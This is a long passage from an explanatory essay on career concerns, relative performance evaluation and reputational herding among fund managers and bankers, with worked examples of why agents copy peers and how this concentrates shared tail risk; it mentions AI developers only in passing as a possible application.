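# Career concerns, herding and shared tail risk among agents judged against their peers

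## Why it can be safer to fail with everyone else

The British economist John Maynard Keynes remarked twice in the 1930s that people who manage other people's money may lose less by failing alongside others than by failing alone. Later economists built a theory around the remark. Fund managers and bankers answer to people who cannot see their skill or the risks they take, and so judge them against their peers. If an error does less harm to a manager's reputation when others made it too, each manager has a reason to copy the rest, and a whole industry may end up exposed to the same rare disaster. Economists developed the theory for finance, but it could also apply to oil companies or the developers of advanced AI if its conditions hold for them.

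The better-known remark comes from Keynes, who wrote in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". The remark appears in a chapter on how investors form long-term expectations. Keynes thought most professional investors hardly try to forecast the distant future and instead guess what the market will pay in a few months. He considered this sensible, because there is no point in paying 25 for something you believe to be worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 three months from now. The few who do buy for the long run, he wrote, attract the most criticism wherever a committee, a board or a bank oversees the money, because they look eccentric and rash to average opinion. If they succeed, that only confirms the impression of rashness, and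 if they fail in the short run, which is very likely, they receive little mercy.

Taken literally, Keynes ranks a conventional failure above an unconventional success. The later theory rests on a weaker assumption, blame sharing, which means that an error damages a manager's reputation less when others made it too. Suppose a popular investment fails 10% of the time and an unpopular one 6%, with equal returns otherwise. Suppose also a manager loses 2 points of reputation by failing with the crowd and 5 by failing alone. The expected loss is 0.2 points for the popular investment and 0.3 for the unpopular one, so the manager picks the investment that fails more often. The client, who loses the same amount of money whichever investment fails, would have picked the unpopular one.

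Keynes made a similar point about bankers five years earlier, in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931). He wrote that a "sound" banker is not one who foresees danger and avoids it, but one who, when ruined, is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him.

The essay also describes how the ruin came about. Banks lent only part of what the property securing a loan was worth, and the rest was their margin. By convention, a margin of 20 to 30% was adequate and 50% was highly conservative, and experience had shown these figures to be reasonably safe in ordinary times. With a 25% margin, a bank lends 75 against an asset worth 100. If the asset falls to 60 and the borrower cannot pay, the bank is short by 15. Keynes reckoned that the main traded commodities had fallen by about 25% on average in eighteen months,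 many of them by 40 to 50% or more, and leading shares in most countries by 40 to 50%. Margins proved too small across the world at about the same time. Outsiders could not easily tell, because a bank that can wait quietly for better times shows no outward sign of trouble.

Keynes's essay is not evidence that bankers copied one another to protect their reputations. He gives no data on what happened to prudent bankers, and he says that very few people foresaw the fall in prices and that individual bankers were not responsible for it. A widely shared honest mistake would have ruined them just as thoroughly.

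### Agents, evaluators and career concerns

Economists analyse the relation between an investor and a fund manager, or a board and a chief executive, as a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act on its behalf but cannot fully observe what the agent does. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on this problem, gives the further examples of a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). In the simplest model, the result equals the agent's effort plus luck. The principal sees the result but has to guess how much of it came from each.

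Problems arise when two sides have different interests and one cannot measure what the other does. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) illustrates this with car insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to take care, and the insurer cannot see each careless act, so it makes the driver pay part of any damage. Employers face the same difficulty and have to compromise, because pay that closely follows results exposes the agent to a great deal of luck, while a flat salary gives no direct reason to make an effort.

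Yet plenty of people on flat salaries work hard. Holmström's explanation, in a model that he published in 1982, is that they are working for their next job or their next rise. In this model the result has three parts: ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the agent's ability at the outset, not even the agent. Employers watch the results, subtract the effort they expect, and divide whatever is left between ability and luck. With normally distributed ability and luck, the share of any surprise that they credit to ability is

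variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of luck).

Suppose employers expect a result of 10 and the agent delivers 14. If they are as unsure about the agent's ability as about luck, they attribute half of the difference to ability and raise their estimate of it by 2. Because employers compete for agents, the higher estimate leads to higher pay. The agent therefore has a reason to work even though no contract rewards this year's result. Employers expect the extra effort and allow for it, so on average it doesn't mislead them. The agent still can't ease off, because a result below expectation would look like a lack of ability.

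Over time, employers become more certain of the agent's ability, so new results change their estimate less and the incentive fades. According to the Nobel Prize account, this is why people in the model work too hard early in their careers and ease off later.

Economists call the effect of all this on today's decisions career concerns. Some of them first hoped that career concerns might solve the principal-agent problem without elaborate contracts. *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) traces the idea from that hope, in work by Eugene Fama and by Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, to Holmström's finding that distortions usually remain, and then to a later literature about herding. Holmström's agent chooses how hard to work, and more effort at least produces more output. The later literature covers other decisions, such as what a fund manager buys, and a choice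 that makes the manager look able may be bad for the client. Holmström also warns that career incentives can grow too strong and lead to wasteful pandering, and that they pull people towards whatever their superiors happen to notice.

### Why evaluators look at peers

The evaluator is whoever does the judging, such as an employer, a client, an investor or a board. An evaluator who learns only that a share fund lost 12% last year learns very little about its manager. If the evaluator also learns that similar funds lost 15%, they can tell that most of the loss came from the market and that this manager did 3 points better than the rest.

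Each manager's result reflects some luck that is common to everyone in the trade and some that is the manager's own. Averaging the results of enough peers roughly cancels their individual luck, leaving the common luck plus the typical level of skill and effort. Subtracting that average from one manager's result therefore removes the common luck. Economists call judgement or pay based on this comparison relative performance evaluation. A chief executive's pay may be tied to the firm's share price relative to those of similar firms for this reason, since tying it to the share price alone would reward or punish the executive for luck that all the firms shared.

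This reflects a general result, the informativeness principle, which Holmström and Steven Shavell published separately in 1979. An extra piece of information improves a contract if and only if it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the result alone does not. Other people's results meet this condition, even though the agent has no control over them, because they help the evaluator work out how much was luck. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) adds that, in its model, making agents compete is useful only because it provides this information.

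Comparing an agent with its peers is therefore reasonable, but an evaluator who does so can mistake the effects of a shared choice for bad luck. A drought hits every farm in a valley whatever the farmers do, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them. But a fall in house prices hits the lenders who chose to lend heavily against houses. If they all made that choice, the loss appears in everyone's results, and subtracting the average removes the consequences of the choice along with the bad luck.

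Holmström says it would generally be unwise to filter the oil price out of oil executives' pay completely, because doing so would distort their investment decisions. He also worries that people who work together may stop cooperating, or start colluding, if they are compared with each other. An evaluator can learn a good deal from peer comparison about who did better than the rest, but very little about whether the whole group chose badly.

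### Tail risk and correlation

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss, named after the thin far end, or tail, of a graph of possible outcomes. A household that never has its chimney swept saves the sweep's fee every year, and in almost every year it is slightly better off than a neighbor who pays for sweeping. Suppose the chance of a serious fire each year is 1 in 100 with an unswept chimney and 1 in 1,000 with a swept one. After ten years, about 90% of unswept houses and 99% of swept ones will have had no serious fire. Someone who judged the two households by ten years of results would find it hard to tell which was running the greater risk, and might well praise the one with the unswept chimney for saving money.

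Many positions in finance pay generously most of the time but carry a small probability of severe losses. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, calls these tail risks and notes that they are the easiest kind of risk to conceal from investors who see only periodic reports.

Correlation is the tendency of two results to move together. Suppose ten colleagues drive to work in separate cars, and each is late one day in fifty, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are late on the same day is small enough for the office to ignore. If they all take the same train instead, and it is also late one day in fifty, each person is late as often as before and the average number of late arrivals per day is still 0.2, but all ten are now late together one day in fifty. None of them could detect the change from their own record of lateness.

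When many agents carry the same tail risk, they have a correlated tail exposure, which means that nothing happens for years and then they all fail together. The banks in Keynes's essay were in roughly this position. Their margins covered ordinary price falls, but a worldwide collapse exceeded a great many of those margins at once. Economists call the risk systemic if the failures are large enough to damage the wider economy.

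### The argument as five premises

These pieces fit together into one argument with five premises.

1. Evaluators cannot directly see an agent's skill or the risks that the agent is running.
2. For want of anything better, they compare the agent with peers.
3. A failure that peers share costs the agent less than a failure alone.
4. The risks that pay under such comparison are hidden tail risks.
5. Copying makes those risks coincide, so that the rare loss strikes many agents together.

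On this argument, we should expect a joint disaster only where agents copy one another into taking the same hidden risk. Blame sharing gives agents a reason to copy, but copying is often harmless and sometimes good, as when surgeons all follow a sound protocol. Hidden tail risk is dangerous, but if ten firms were hiding ten unrelated risks, they would tend to fail one at a time and the survivors could carry on.

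The claims about peer comparison, tail risk and herding need separate evidence. Proof that boards dismiss managers who lag behind their peers would support the claim about comparison but not the one about tail risk. Proof that many banks lost money on the same assets would show that their risks coincided, but not that any bank had copied another. A profession may also satisfy some of the premises and not others. For instance, where evaluators can inspect risks directly, agents cannot hide tail risk from them, however closely the evaluators compare one agent with another.

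Evaluators compare agents with their peers because peers' results carry information, and agents copy their peers because, under that comparison, copying protects their careers. Nobody has to be foolish for this to happen, and the agents don't need to agree on anything among themselves. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) gave the idea its first well-known formal model. It describes managers who ignore their own information and mimic others, which is rational given their concern for reputation, although society loses by it.

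In 1931 Keynes called bankers blind by nature and dismissed the idea of a bankers' conspiracy, saying he only wished there were one. In 1936, however, he put the short-sightedness of professional investors down to the way investment markets work, not to wrong-headedness. The two diagnoses are hard to tell apart from outside, since a banker who cannot see the danger will make the same loans as one who sees it but judges it safer to stay with the crowd. But they call for different remedies. Better forecasts might help the first banker but would do little for the second, who already has the forecast and has decided that acting on it alone is too risky.

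## How a concern for reputation makes a manager copy against private evidence

Blame sharing does not require careless or unfair evaluators. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, evaluators draw the correct conclusion from everything they see, yet managers still copy their peers for the sake of reputation, even when their own evidence points the other way. Economists call this reputational herding.

### Two managers and a market

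*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the model. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project. The project makes money in a good state of the world and loses money in a bad one, and a manager who declines earns nothing in either state. Each manager is either "smart" or "dumb", and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which.

Before deciding, each manager receives a private signal, either good or bad, that the other manager and the market cannot see. The signal is informative about the state if the manager is smart and is noise if the manager is dumb. The first manager chooses, and the second sees that choice before making their own. Everyone then learns the state, even if both managers declined, and the market (future employers and clients) revises its opinion of each manager based on both choices and the outcome. The managers care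 only about that opinion.

Two further assumptions are important. First, smart managers' signals are correlated because these managers all see parts of the same truth, while dumb managers' signals are independent of one another. If something unforeseeable misleads one smart manager, it probably misleads the others. Second, smart and dumb managers are equally likely to receive a good signal, so a manager learns nothing about their own ability from the signal alone.

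### A worked example

Suppose half of all managers are smart and the two states are equally likely. A smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two smart managers always get the same signal. A dumb manager's signal is an independent coin flip.

Take 400 pairs of managers, 100 for each combination of types, and count how often their signals turn out right or wrong.

| Types in the pair | Both right | Both wrong | Only second right | Only second wrong |
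|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both smart | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Only first smart | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Only second smart | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Neither smart | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All pairs | 185 | 65 | 75 | 75 |
| Pairs in which the second is smart | 120 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Chance that the second is smart | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

In the third row, for example, the second manager's signal is right in 80 pairs, and the first manager's coin flip agrees with it in 40 of them. The last row applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. It shows the share of pairs with each outcome in which the second manager is smart. For a manager who was right alone, this is 40 ÷ 75, or about 0.53.

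Now suppose the first manager has invested and the second has a bad signal. The second manager can infer that the first had a good signal. The two signals are equally reliable, so they cancel out and the good state is as likely as it was at the start, 50%. If the market takes choices at face value, as though each manager simply acted on the signal, the second manager can expect:

- from copying, 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.46, or about 0.56
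- from dissenting, 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.13, or about 0.33

Copying is much better for the second manager's reputation than dissenting. Two smart managers never disagree in this example, so disagreement rules out the combination in which both are smart. Of the three equally likely combinations that remain, the second manager is smart in only one, which is why the figure for dissent is low. The market learns of the disagreement only if the second manager dissents.

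A manager who succeeds alone ends up with a reputation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for one who fails in company, so Keynes's maxim is not literally true here. But the second manager can only choose whether to stand alone, not whether to succeed, and half the time standing alone ends in failure and a reputation of 0.13.

The market can also work out that the second manager will copy regardless of the signal. It then learns nothing from the second choice, and its estimate stays at 0.50 whether the project succeeds or fails. Copying is still better for the second manager than dissent, as long as the market would take dissent to mean that the two managers' signals disagreed. Nobody then gains by behaving differently, and the market is right about how everyone behaves, so economists call this an equilibrium.

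Copying is not the only possible equilibrium. These managers have no direct stake in which choice they make, so in principle the market could attach any meaning to a choice. Moreno de Barreda points out that the second manager could just as well do the opposite of the first every time. Scharfstein and Stein avoid this ambiguity by assuming that choices have the meaning that is best for the client.

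The first manager has nobody to copy and follows the signal. That choice has a 65% chance of being right, since half of managers are right 80% of the time and half are right 50% of the time. The market's estimate of the probability that the manager is in the better half rises to 0.615 after a correct choice and falls to 0.286 after a wrong one. On average, the estimate is therefore 0.50 if the manager follows the signal and 0.40 if the manager goes against it.

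### Where blame sharing comes from

One source of blame sharing in the example is that the same bad luck can mislead two smart managers. If the market takes the managers' choices at face value, it puts the probability that the second manager is smart at 0.46 after a shared error and 0.13 after a lone one. Of the 65 pairs that are wrong together, 20 consist of two smart managers, who can never produce a lone error, so a shared error is weaker evidence of low ability.

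The other source is the copying itself. When the market expects the second manager to follow the first whatever their own signal, a shared failure doesn't hurt the second manager's reputation, because it reveals nothing about that signal. A shared success doesn't improve it, for the same reason, so the second manager gives up the chance of a better reputation in return for protection against a worse one.

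The first kind of blame sharing disappears if smart managers' signals are as independent of one another as everyone else's. The second manager's reputation is then 0.615 after a correct choice and 0.286 after a wrong one, whatever the first manager did. When the two managers' signals conflict and the odds are even, copying and dissenting both give the second manager an expected reputation of 0.45. Scharfstein and Stein inferred from this tie that their result requires smart managers' errors to be at least partly correlated.

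### Copying without correlated signals

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that the inference holds only when the odds are exactly even, because the tie depends on that. At any other odds, managers with independent signals copy as well.

This example uses the same accuracies as before, but all the signals are independent and the good state initially has a 60% chance. The project gains 1 in the good state and loses 2 in the bad one, so a client would want it only if the chance of the good state were above two-thirds.

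If the first manager gets a good signal, the chance of the good state rises to

(0.6 × 0.65) ÷ (0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35) ≈ 0.74.

The manager invests, and the client's expected gain is about 0.2. After a bad signal, the chance would fall to about 0.45, and the manager would decline. Both choices are good for the manager's reputation and for the client.

Suppose the first manager invests and the second gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out again, which brings the chance of the good state back to 0.6. The client's expected result from a second investment is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the second manager ought to decline. But if the market expects honesty, the manager's expected reputation is

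- from investing, 0.6 × 0.615 + 0.4 × 0.286 ≈ 0.48
- from declining, 0.4 × 0.615 + 0.6 × 0.286 ≈ 0.42

so the manager invests at the client's expense. Honest choice has broken down, because a market that trusted the second manager to be honest would give that manager a reason not to be. The market stops trusting the choice, and the second manager invests whatever the signal.

This manager's reputation depends only on being right, while the client also cares how much they gain or lose. At 60%, the project is more likely to succeed than fail, which is enough for the manager but not for a client who could lose twice as much as they could gain. If the gain and the loss were equal, the manager would do what a fully informed client would want.

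In this example, a manager can be honest only if the chance of the good state is between 35% and 65% before the signal arrives. Outside that range, a single contrary signal isn't strong enough to move the chance across 50%, so the manager follows the more likely state whatever the signal. The first manager's investment has already raised the chance to 74%, which is outside the range.

Starting with even odds only delays herding. After two honest managers have invested, the chance of the good state is about 78%. A third manager with a bad signal lowers that estimate to 65% and still invests. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that herding starts in any long enough line of managers with independent signals of this sort, whatever the initial odds. They also found that, if a third, uninformative signal is added to the model, the second manager may copy the first even when the initial odds are equal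 and the signals are independent.

On this account, managers can copy to protect their reputations even if smart managers' mistakes are unrelated. The first manager's choice makes one outcome look likelier, and the second manager copies because betting against that outcome is less likely to make him look smart. If smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, they can also share the blame, which strengthens the incentive to copy. Blame sharing matters most when managers know something about their own ability.

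### What society loses

Clients bear the immediate loss. In the second example, after the first manager has invested, the second has a bad signal about 43% of the time. An honest second manager, who would decline in those cases, earns the client about 0.29 on average, compared with about 0.21 for one who always copies.

Copying also hurts everyone who decides later, because a copied choice hides the copier's private signal. A third manager who sees the first two invest learns of only one good signal. Later managers would learn nothing more from another hundred investments, even if most of those hundred managers had privately seen evidence against the project.

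This second loss can occur without a concern for reputation. If gains and losses are equal and signals are independent, managers who cared only about profit would copy in the same circumstances, because others' choices would be better evidence than their own signals. This is called an informational cascade. A concern for reputation adds to the loss when it leads managers to copy where profit alone would not.

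Copying can make managers too cautious as well as too bold. In the first example, with correlated signals and even odds, a second manager who copies an investment despite a bad signal loses 0.25 on average if the project can gain 1 or lose 1.5. If the project can instead gain 1.5 or lose 1, and the first manager declines, a second manager who copies despite a good signal passes up an average gain of 0.25. The model gives managers a reason to follow whoever went first but no reason to prefer risk, so any pull towards hidden tail risk would have to come from outside the model.

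### Managers who know how good they are

Managers in the basic model have no idea how good they are at their job, though most people have some. Ottaviani and Sørensen report Brett Trueman's earlier finding that managers with private knowledge of their own ability have a reason to set themselves apart. If they know their ability perfectly and signals are independent, herding cannot occur. The smart managers follow their signals, and the dumb ones partly imitate the smart ones.

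More realistically, each manager has partial knowledge of their own ability, such as a private hint that they are promising or unpromising. With the first example's numbers, the second manager copies as long as even a promising manager has less than a two-thirds chance of being smart. If signals are independent, that threshold falls to about 55%. When the chance is between 55% and two-thirds, managers copy only if smart people tend to make the same mistakes, so blame sharing in Scharfstein and Stein's original sense does matter in that range.

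Above the threshold, clients are no better off. Promising managers act on their own signals, but some unpromising ones contradict the first manager just to look promising. This anti-herding wastes the first manager's information, whereas herding wastes the second's. Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, reached the same conclusion in general form, that managers who know nothing about their ability herd and those who know enough about it anti-herd inefficiently. If managers learn about their ability over their careers, beginners should copy more than veterans.

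Yan (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*. In Yan's model, a good reputation makes managers less likely to copy, because it gives them more confidence in their own signals and softens the effect of a bad outcome. They copy more when their information is more closely correlated, which helps to distinguish reputational herding from informational herding. Yan tested the model by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability, and the results fit it overall. Yan notes that earlier research predicted a different effect of reputation, so this part of the theory does not seem settled.

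### Timing, pay and what evaluators can see

The model also fixes the order of moves. One manager has to go first, and the others have something to copy because that manager acts honestly. Outside the model, a manager can often wait. Chari and Kehoe (2002) dropped the fixed order in *On the Robustness of Herds* and found that herds still form, although the herds in their model are informational and involve no concern for reputation.

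When managers can choose when to act, concern for reputation can lead them to act together even if none of them copies an earlier choice. In *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in*, Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2012) consider managers who must decide when to abandon a failing business. Closing it suggests a lack of ability, so they put it off. They wait longer if an industry-wide shock, such as a jump in the price of raw materials, might give them an excuse to close at the same time as abler managers. When such a shock comes, many businesses may close together.

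Few managers care only about reputation, since many also receive a share of the profits. In the second example, investing against the bad signal costs the client 0.2 and raises the manager's expected reputation by about 0.066 if the market expects honesty. A manager who bears 10% of gains and losses would lose 0.02, and so would stay honest only if moving from being thought certainly dumb to certainly smart were worth less than about 0.3 to the manager, or 30% of what the client stands to gain from a successful project. That is a small amount for a reputation on which a career depends. Managers would be more likely to stay honest if they bore a larger share of the losses or if reputation mattered less in their jobs.

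The model also requires the market to see what each manager chose and how the project turned out, even if neither manager invested. This might be reasonable for a large pension fund that receives a full list of its manager's holdings, but most people who put their savings into a fund have only a vague idea of what it owns. And if no one can find out how a rejected investment would have turned out, a manager may never get credit for being right alone.

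### Adding a market price

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the second manager faces the same terms as the first, but the prices of most financial assets change as people trade them. If several managers buy a share, its price rises, and a manager who privately thinks it is worth less can profit by selling. In a simple market where traders care only about profit, this keeps them acting on their own signals, and the price moves towards the asset's true value.

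*Information Aggregation in Financial Markets with Career Concerns* (Dasgupta and Prat, 2004) adds concern for reputation to a market of this kind. Fund managers trade one at a time in an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 1. Dealers set the price at the asset's expected value given all the trades so far, and some other traders buy and sell at random. Each manager cares about both profit and reputation.

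If the price is 0.90 and a manager's signal is right 65% of the time, a bad signal lowers the manager's own estimate to 0.83. Selling then brings an average profit of at most 0.07, but the manager sees an 83% chance that the sale will look like a mistake. With the reputations used earlier, selling yields an average reputation of 0.34 and buying yields 0.56. At a price of 0.99, the profit from selling is less than 0.01, and the reputational case against selling is even stronger.

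As the price becomes more accurate, managers can make less money from a private signal and risk more damage to their reputations by contradicting the crowd. Beyond some point, they trade the same way whatever they know. Their trades then contain no information, so the price stops moving, possibly near the wrong value. Dasgupta and Prat proved that this happens whenever managers care about reputation at all, though the weaker the concern, the closer the price can get to the truth before it stops. In the most extreme case, the price stays between about one-third and two-thirds permanently. This happens only if managers care about almost nothing except reputation, and if most are nearly useless but a few are nearly always right.

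Smart managers' errors are independent in this model, so the copying doesn't depend on common mistakes. Managers also copy each other if they care about their reputation relative to their peers'. Informed traders with no career concerns keep acting on their signals and eventually bring the price to its true value, but this can take a very long time if there are only a few of them.

Prices in that model may not reach the asset's true value, but nobody systematically overpays. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010) instead gives the dealers enough market power to charge more than the asset is worth. The paper quotes Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, who said in 2001 that some operators had decided "it is better to be wrong along with everybody else" than to risk being right or wrong alone.

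Suppose managers have been buying and the market now puts the chance that the asset is worth 1 at 80%. Suppose also, as in this model, that half the managers have perfect information and the rest are guessing. A manager with a favorable signal then values the asset at about 0.92. Buying also helps the manager's reputation, so the manager will pay more than 0.92, and the dealer raises the price to charge for that benefit. A manager with an unfavorable signal would like to sell for profit but fears looking dumb, and so does nothing. Traders who use their own firm's money have no reputation to protect, so they either sell or stay out.

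The price therefore tends to keep rising for a while if enough of the traders are fund managers, because the next manager will buy or abstain but never sell. In the long run buyers lose on average, because they paid more than the asset was worth on the available evidence. Longer runs of purchases lead to larger reversals. Dasgupta and colleagues cite studies which found that share prices rose in the short run and reversed in the long run after institutions bought heavily, although this pattern alone can't show why the institutions bought.

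### A test in the laboratory

Researchers who study real markets can rarely see what a manager privately knew, so they struggle to tell copying from agreement. Roider and Voskort (2015), in *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets*, addressed this problem by running a simplified version of Dasgupta and Prat's market in a laboratory with 90 participants. Three investors each received a private signal and took turns buying one of two assets. The signals were right 90% of the time for good investors and 50% for bad ones. In one round, investors earned only their trading profits. In another, participants acting as employers also bid for each investor's services after seeing the choices and the outcome.

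In theory, when the first two investors agree and the third investor's own signal points the other way, the third should copy them in the round with employers but not in the round without. The third investor copied in about 42% of these cases in the round with employers, and in about 44% in the round without, where copying was never to the investor's advantage. Adding a concern for reputation made no measurable difference, and many participants seem to have copied for some other reason.

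This result fits the theory poorly, but it can be partly explained. The first two investors did not always act on their own signals, so their agreement was weaker evidence than if they had. When Roider and Voskort recalculated the third investor's prospects using what the others actually did, copying was no longer the better choice, even with employers watching. The participants may therefore have had no incentive to copy. If so, the experiment shows how easily noisy behaviour can remove that incentive, but it is weaker evidence of how people respond to one.

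The experiment also used independent signals, so it did not test the idea that smart people make the same mistakes. The employers' bids are nevertheless weak evidence of blame sharing. Employers bid an average of 3.4 points for a third investor who had failed together with both predecessors, against 2.4 for one who had failed in any other pattern. With only 30 employers, the difference was borderline significant. Success mattered far more to employers, who bid an average of 9 to 10 points for a successful third investor whether or not others had succeeded too.

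## Other reasons firms act alike, and why peer comparison sometimes drives them apart

Many of Roider and Voskort's laboratory investors seem to have copied others for some reason other than reputation, and firms outside the laboratory may do so too. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) counts as herding only decisions that change because of what others have decided. An investor who drops a plan to buy a share on learning that others have stayed away is herding, but two investors who both sell because interest rates have just risen are not, even though their trades look identical.

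Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, describe three rational reasons to copy: reputation, learning from other people's choices, and direct gains from doing what others do. Firms can also act alike without copying, because they share information, rules or suppliers.

### Learning from what others do

Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, set out the theory of informational cascades in 1992. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The first investor follows her signal. If she invests, the second investor knows that her signal was good. If his own is bad, the two signals cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either choice.

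If both of them invest, the third investor can infer that the first signal was good and that the second probably was. Even with a bad signal, she puts the chance of a good project at about 57%, so she invests. She would also have invested with a good signal, so the fourth investor learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, as is everyone after him, so they all invest too.

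Cascades start quickly. Bikhchandani and Sharma put the probability that one has started at over 93% after four people and over 99% after eight, even if signals are barely better than chance. In the example, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of someone who ignores everyone else. A hundred investors who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong, but in a cascade the hundredth investor knows hardly more than the third. The order of the signals also matters, since two good signals followed by two bad ones lead everyone to invest, while the same four in reverse order lead everyone to decline.

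Someone in a cascade has no evaluator to please, so she would copy even with her own money, in secret, or in her last year before retirement. But she would stop if she learned that the first two investors had chosen at random, whereas a manager worried about reputation might keep copying them if the evaluators hadn't found out.

Prices also help distinguish cascades from reputational herding. Simple cascades never start if the price adjusts after every trade, although herding can still occur if traders don't know how many of the others are well informed. Reputational herding can persist without that uncertainty even when the price adjusts, as in Dasgupta and Prat's model.

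### Gaining from doing the same

Some choices become more attractive as more people make them. A depositor who sees a queue outside a bank has reason to join it even if she thinks the bank was sound that morning, because a bank that has to sell long-term investments quickly may run out of money before it has paid everyone. Devenow and Welch give stock exchanges as a slower example. The United States had about 250 of them in the nineteenth century and fewer than a tenth as many by the 1990s, perhaps because traders do best where most other traders already are. Banks also have an incentive to act alike if they expect a rescue only when many of them fail together.

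The depositor doesn't care how she looks to anyone. Unlike someone in a cascade, she would join the queue even if she knew the people at the front had believed a false rumor.

A pay contract can create a similar incentive. Suppose a fund manager's bonus rises with the fund's return and falls with the return on a share index. The manager can make the bonus certain only by holding exactly what is in the index. Even a manager with complete job security would have this reason to stay close to the index, and would lose it if the contract changed. It is not clear whether clients are worse off. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model with one risky asset in which such a contract is the best an employer can offer, and another with several risky assets in which such contracts are inefficient.

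### Sharing information, rules or suppliers

Firms that cannot see one another may still act alike. The simplest cause is public news, such as a rise in interest rates that makes shares less attractive to everyone. Rules can also make investors act alike. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine a country whose residents may not invest abroad. If prospects get worse overseas, foreigners buy the country's shares from residents. The foreigners then look like a buying herd and the residents like a selling herd, though neither group has copied anyone. A shared supplier can have a similar effect. If ten lenders buy their credit scores from one company, an error in the scores can lead all ten to make the same bad loans.

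If firms act alike because of a common source, such as a rule or a supplier, the similarity should appear in many of them at about the same time instead of spreading from one to the next. It should also be absent among firms the source doesn't reach, such as those outside the country that made the rule or lenders that use a different supplier.

| Why firms act alike | Would they still do so if evaluators stopped watching? | If managers felt secure in their jobs? | If they could not see one another's choices? |
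|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | No | Less | No |
| Informational cascade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Direct gain | Yes | Yes | Only if they could guess what others would do |
| Shared information, rules or suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Real cases rarely allow such clean tests. Devenow and Welch recount Raghuram Rajan's 1994 study of New England banks, which for many quarters did not set aside more money for bad loans even though their losses were mounting. Once the first bank did so, almost all the others followed immediately. Rajan attributed this to reputation, because a bank that admits to bad loans alone looks badly run but can blame the local economy if the others admit to them too. But Devenow and Welch also list banks' decisions to write down loans as something cascades might explain, and the other banks may have learned something new about their own borrowers from the first bank's announcement.

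### Measuring herding

In 1992 Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a measure of herding that many later studies adopted. For stock *i* in quarter *t*, it is

H(i,t) = |p(i,t) − p(t)| − AF(i,t).

Here p(i,t) is the proportion of buyers among the managers who traded the stock, and p(t) is its average across all the stocks managers traded. The last term, AF(i,t), adjusts for chance. A few managers who decide independently will seldom split exactly in line with the average, so the formula subtracts the gap expected from chance alone.

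Suppose ten managers trade a stock in a quarter when half of all managers' trades are purchases, and eight of the ten buy it. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. For ten independent managers the average gap is about 0.12, so the measure is 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. A split of eight to two or wider would happen by chance about 11% of the time, so researchers average the measure over thousands of stocks and quarters.

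The averages are small. Lakonishok and colleagues studied 341 managers of American pension and endowment money between 1985 and 1989, and found an average of 2.7 percentage points. This means that if 100 of these managers traded a typical stock, 2.7 more of them were on the same side than if they had decided independently. A study of 274 mutual funds found 2.5 points, and Russ Wermers found 3.4 for nearly all American mutual funds between 1975 and 1994. The figures were higher for small companies. Less public information exists about them, so managers may pay more attention to what others do.

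The measure cannot show why managers traded alike, because it only counts buyers and sellers. Eight managers who read the same profit forecast produce the same number as eight who copied a ninth. Bikhchandani and Sharma think researchers can remove some of the effect of public news, but would find it very hard to separate the remaining causes without data on what the managers expected.

A low figure doesn't rule out copying either. Managers usually learn about one another's holdings late, so they may copy one another's choice of industries or countries instead of individual stocks. The measure also ignores how much each manager bought.

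Wermers found that stocks that funds bought in herds outperformed those they sold in herds over the next six months. He took this as a sign that the funds were helping prices to absorb news faster. The finding is harder to reconcile with managers copying others against their better judgement, unless the prices fell back later, as in the studies that Dasgupta and colleagues cite.

### Standing out to look able

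Every motive so far makes firms more alike, but a concern for reputation can also drive them apart. In Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager exaggerates their own information, but later they become too reluctant to act on new information.

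Suppose everyone expects a product's sales to grow by 4%, and a new manager has private evidence that points to 10%. Someone with excellent evidence would raise the forecast to perhaps 8%, and someone with poor evidence to 5%. A big change suggests good evidence, so the manager raises the forecast by more than the evidence justifies. A year later, new evidence points to 3%. A large cut would suggest that the first forecast was badly informed, so the manager barely lowers it.

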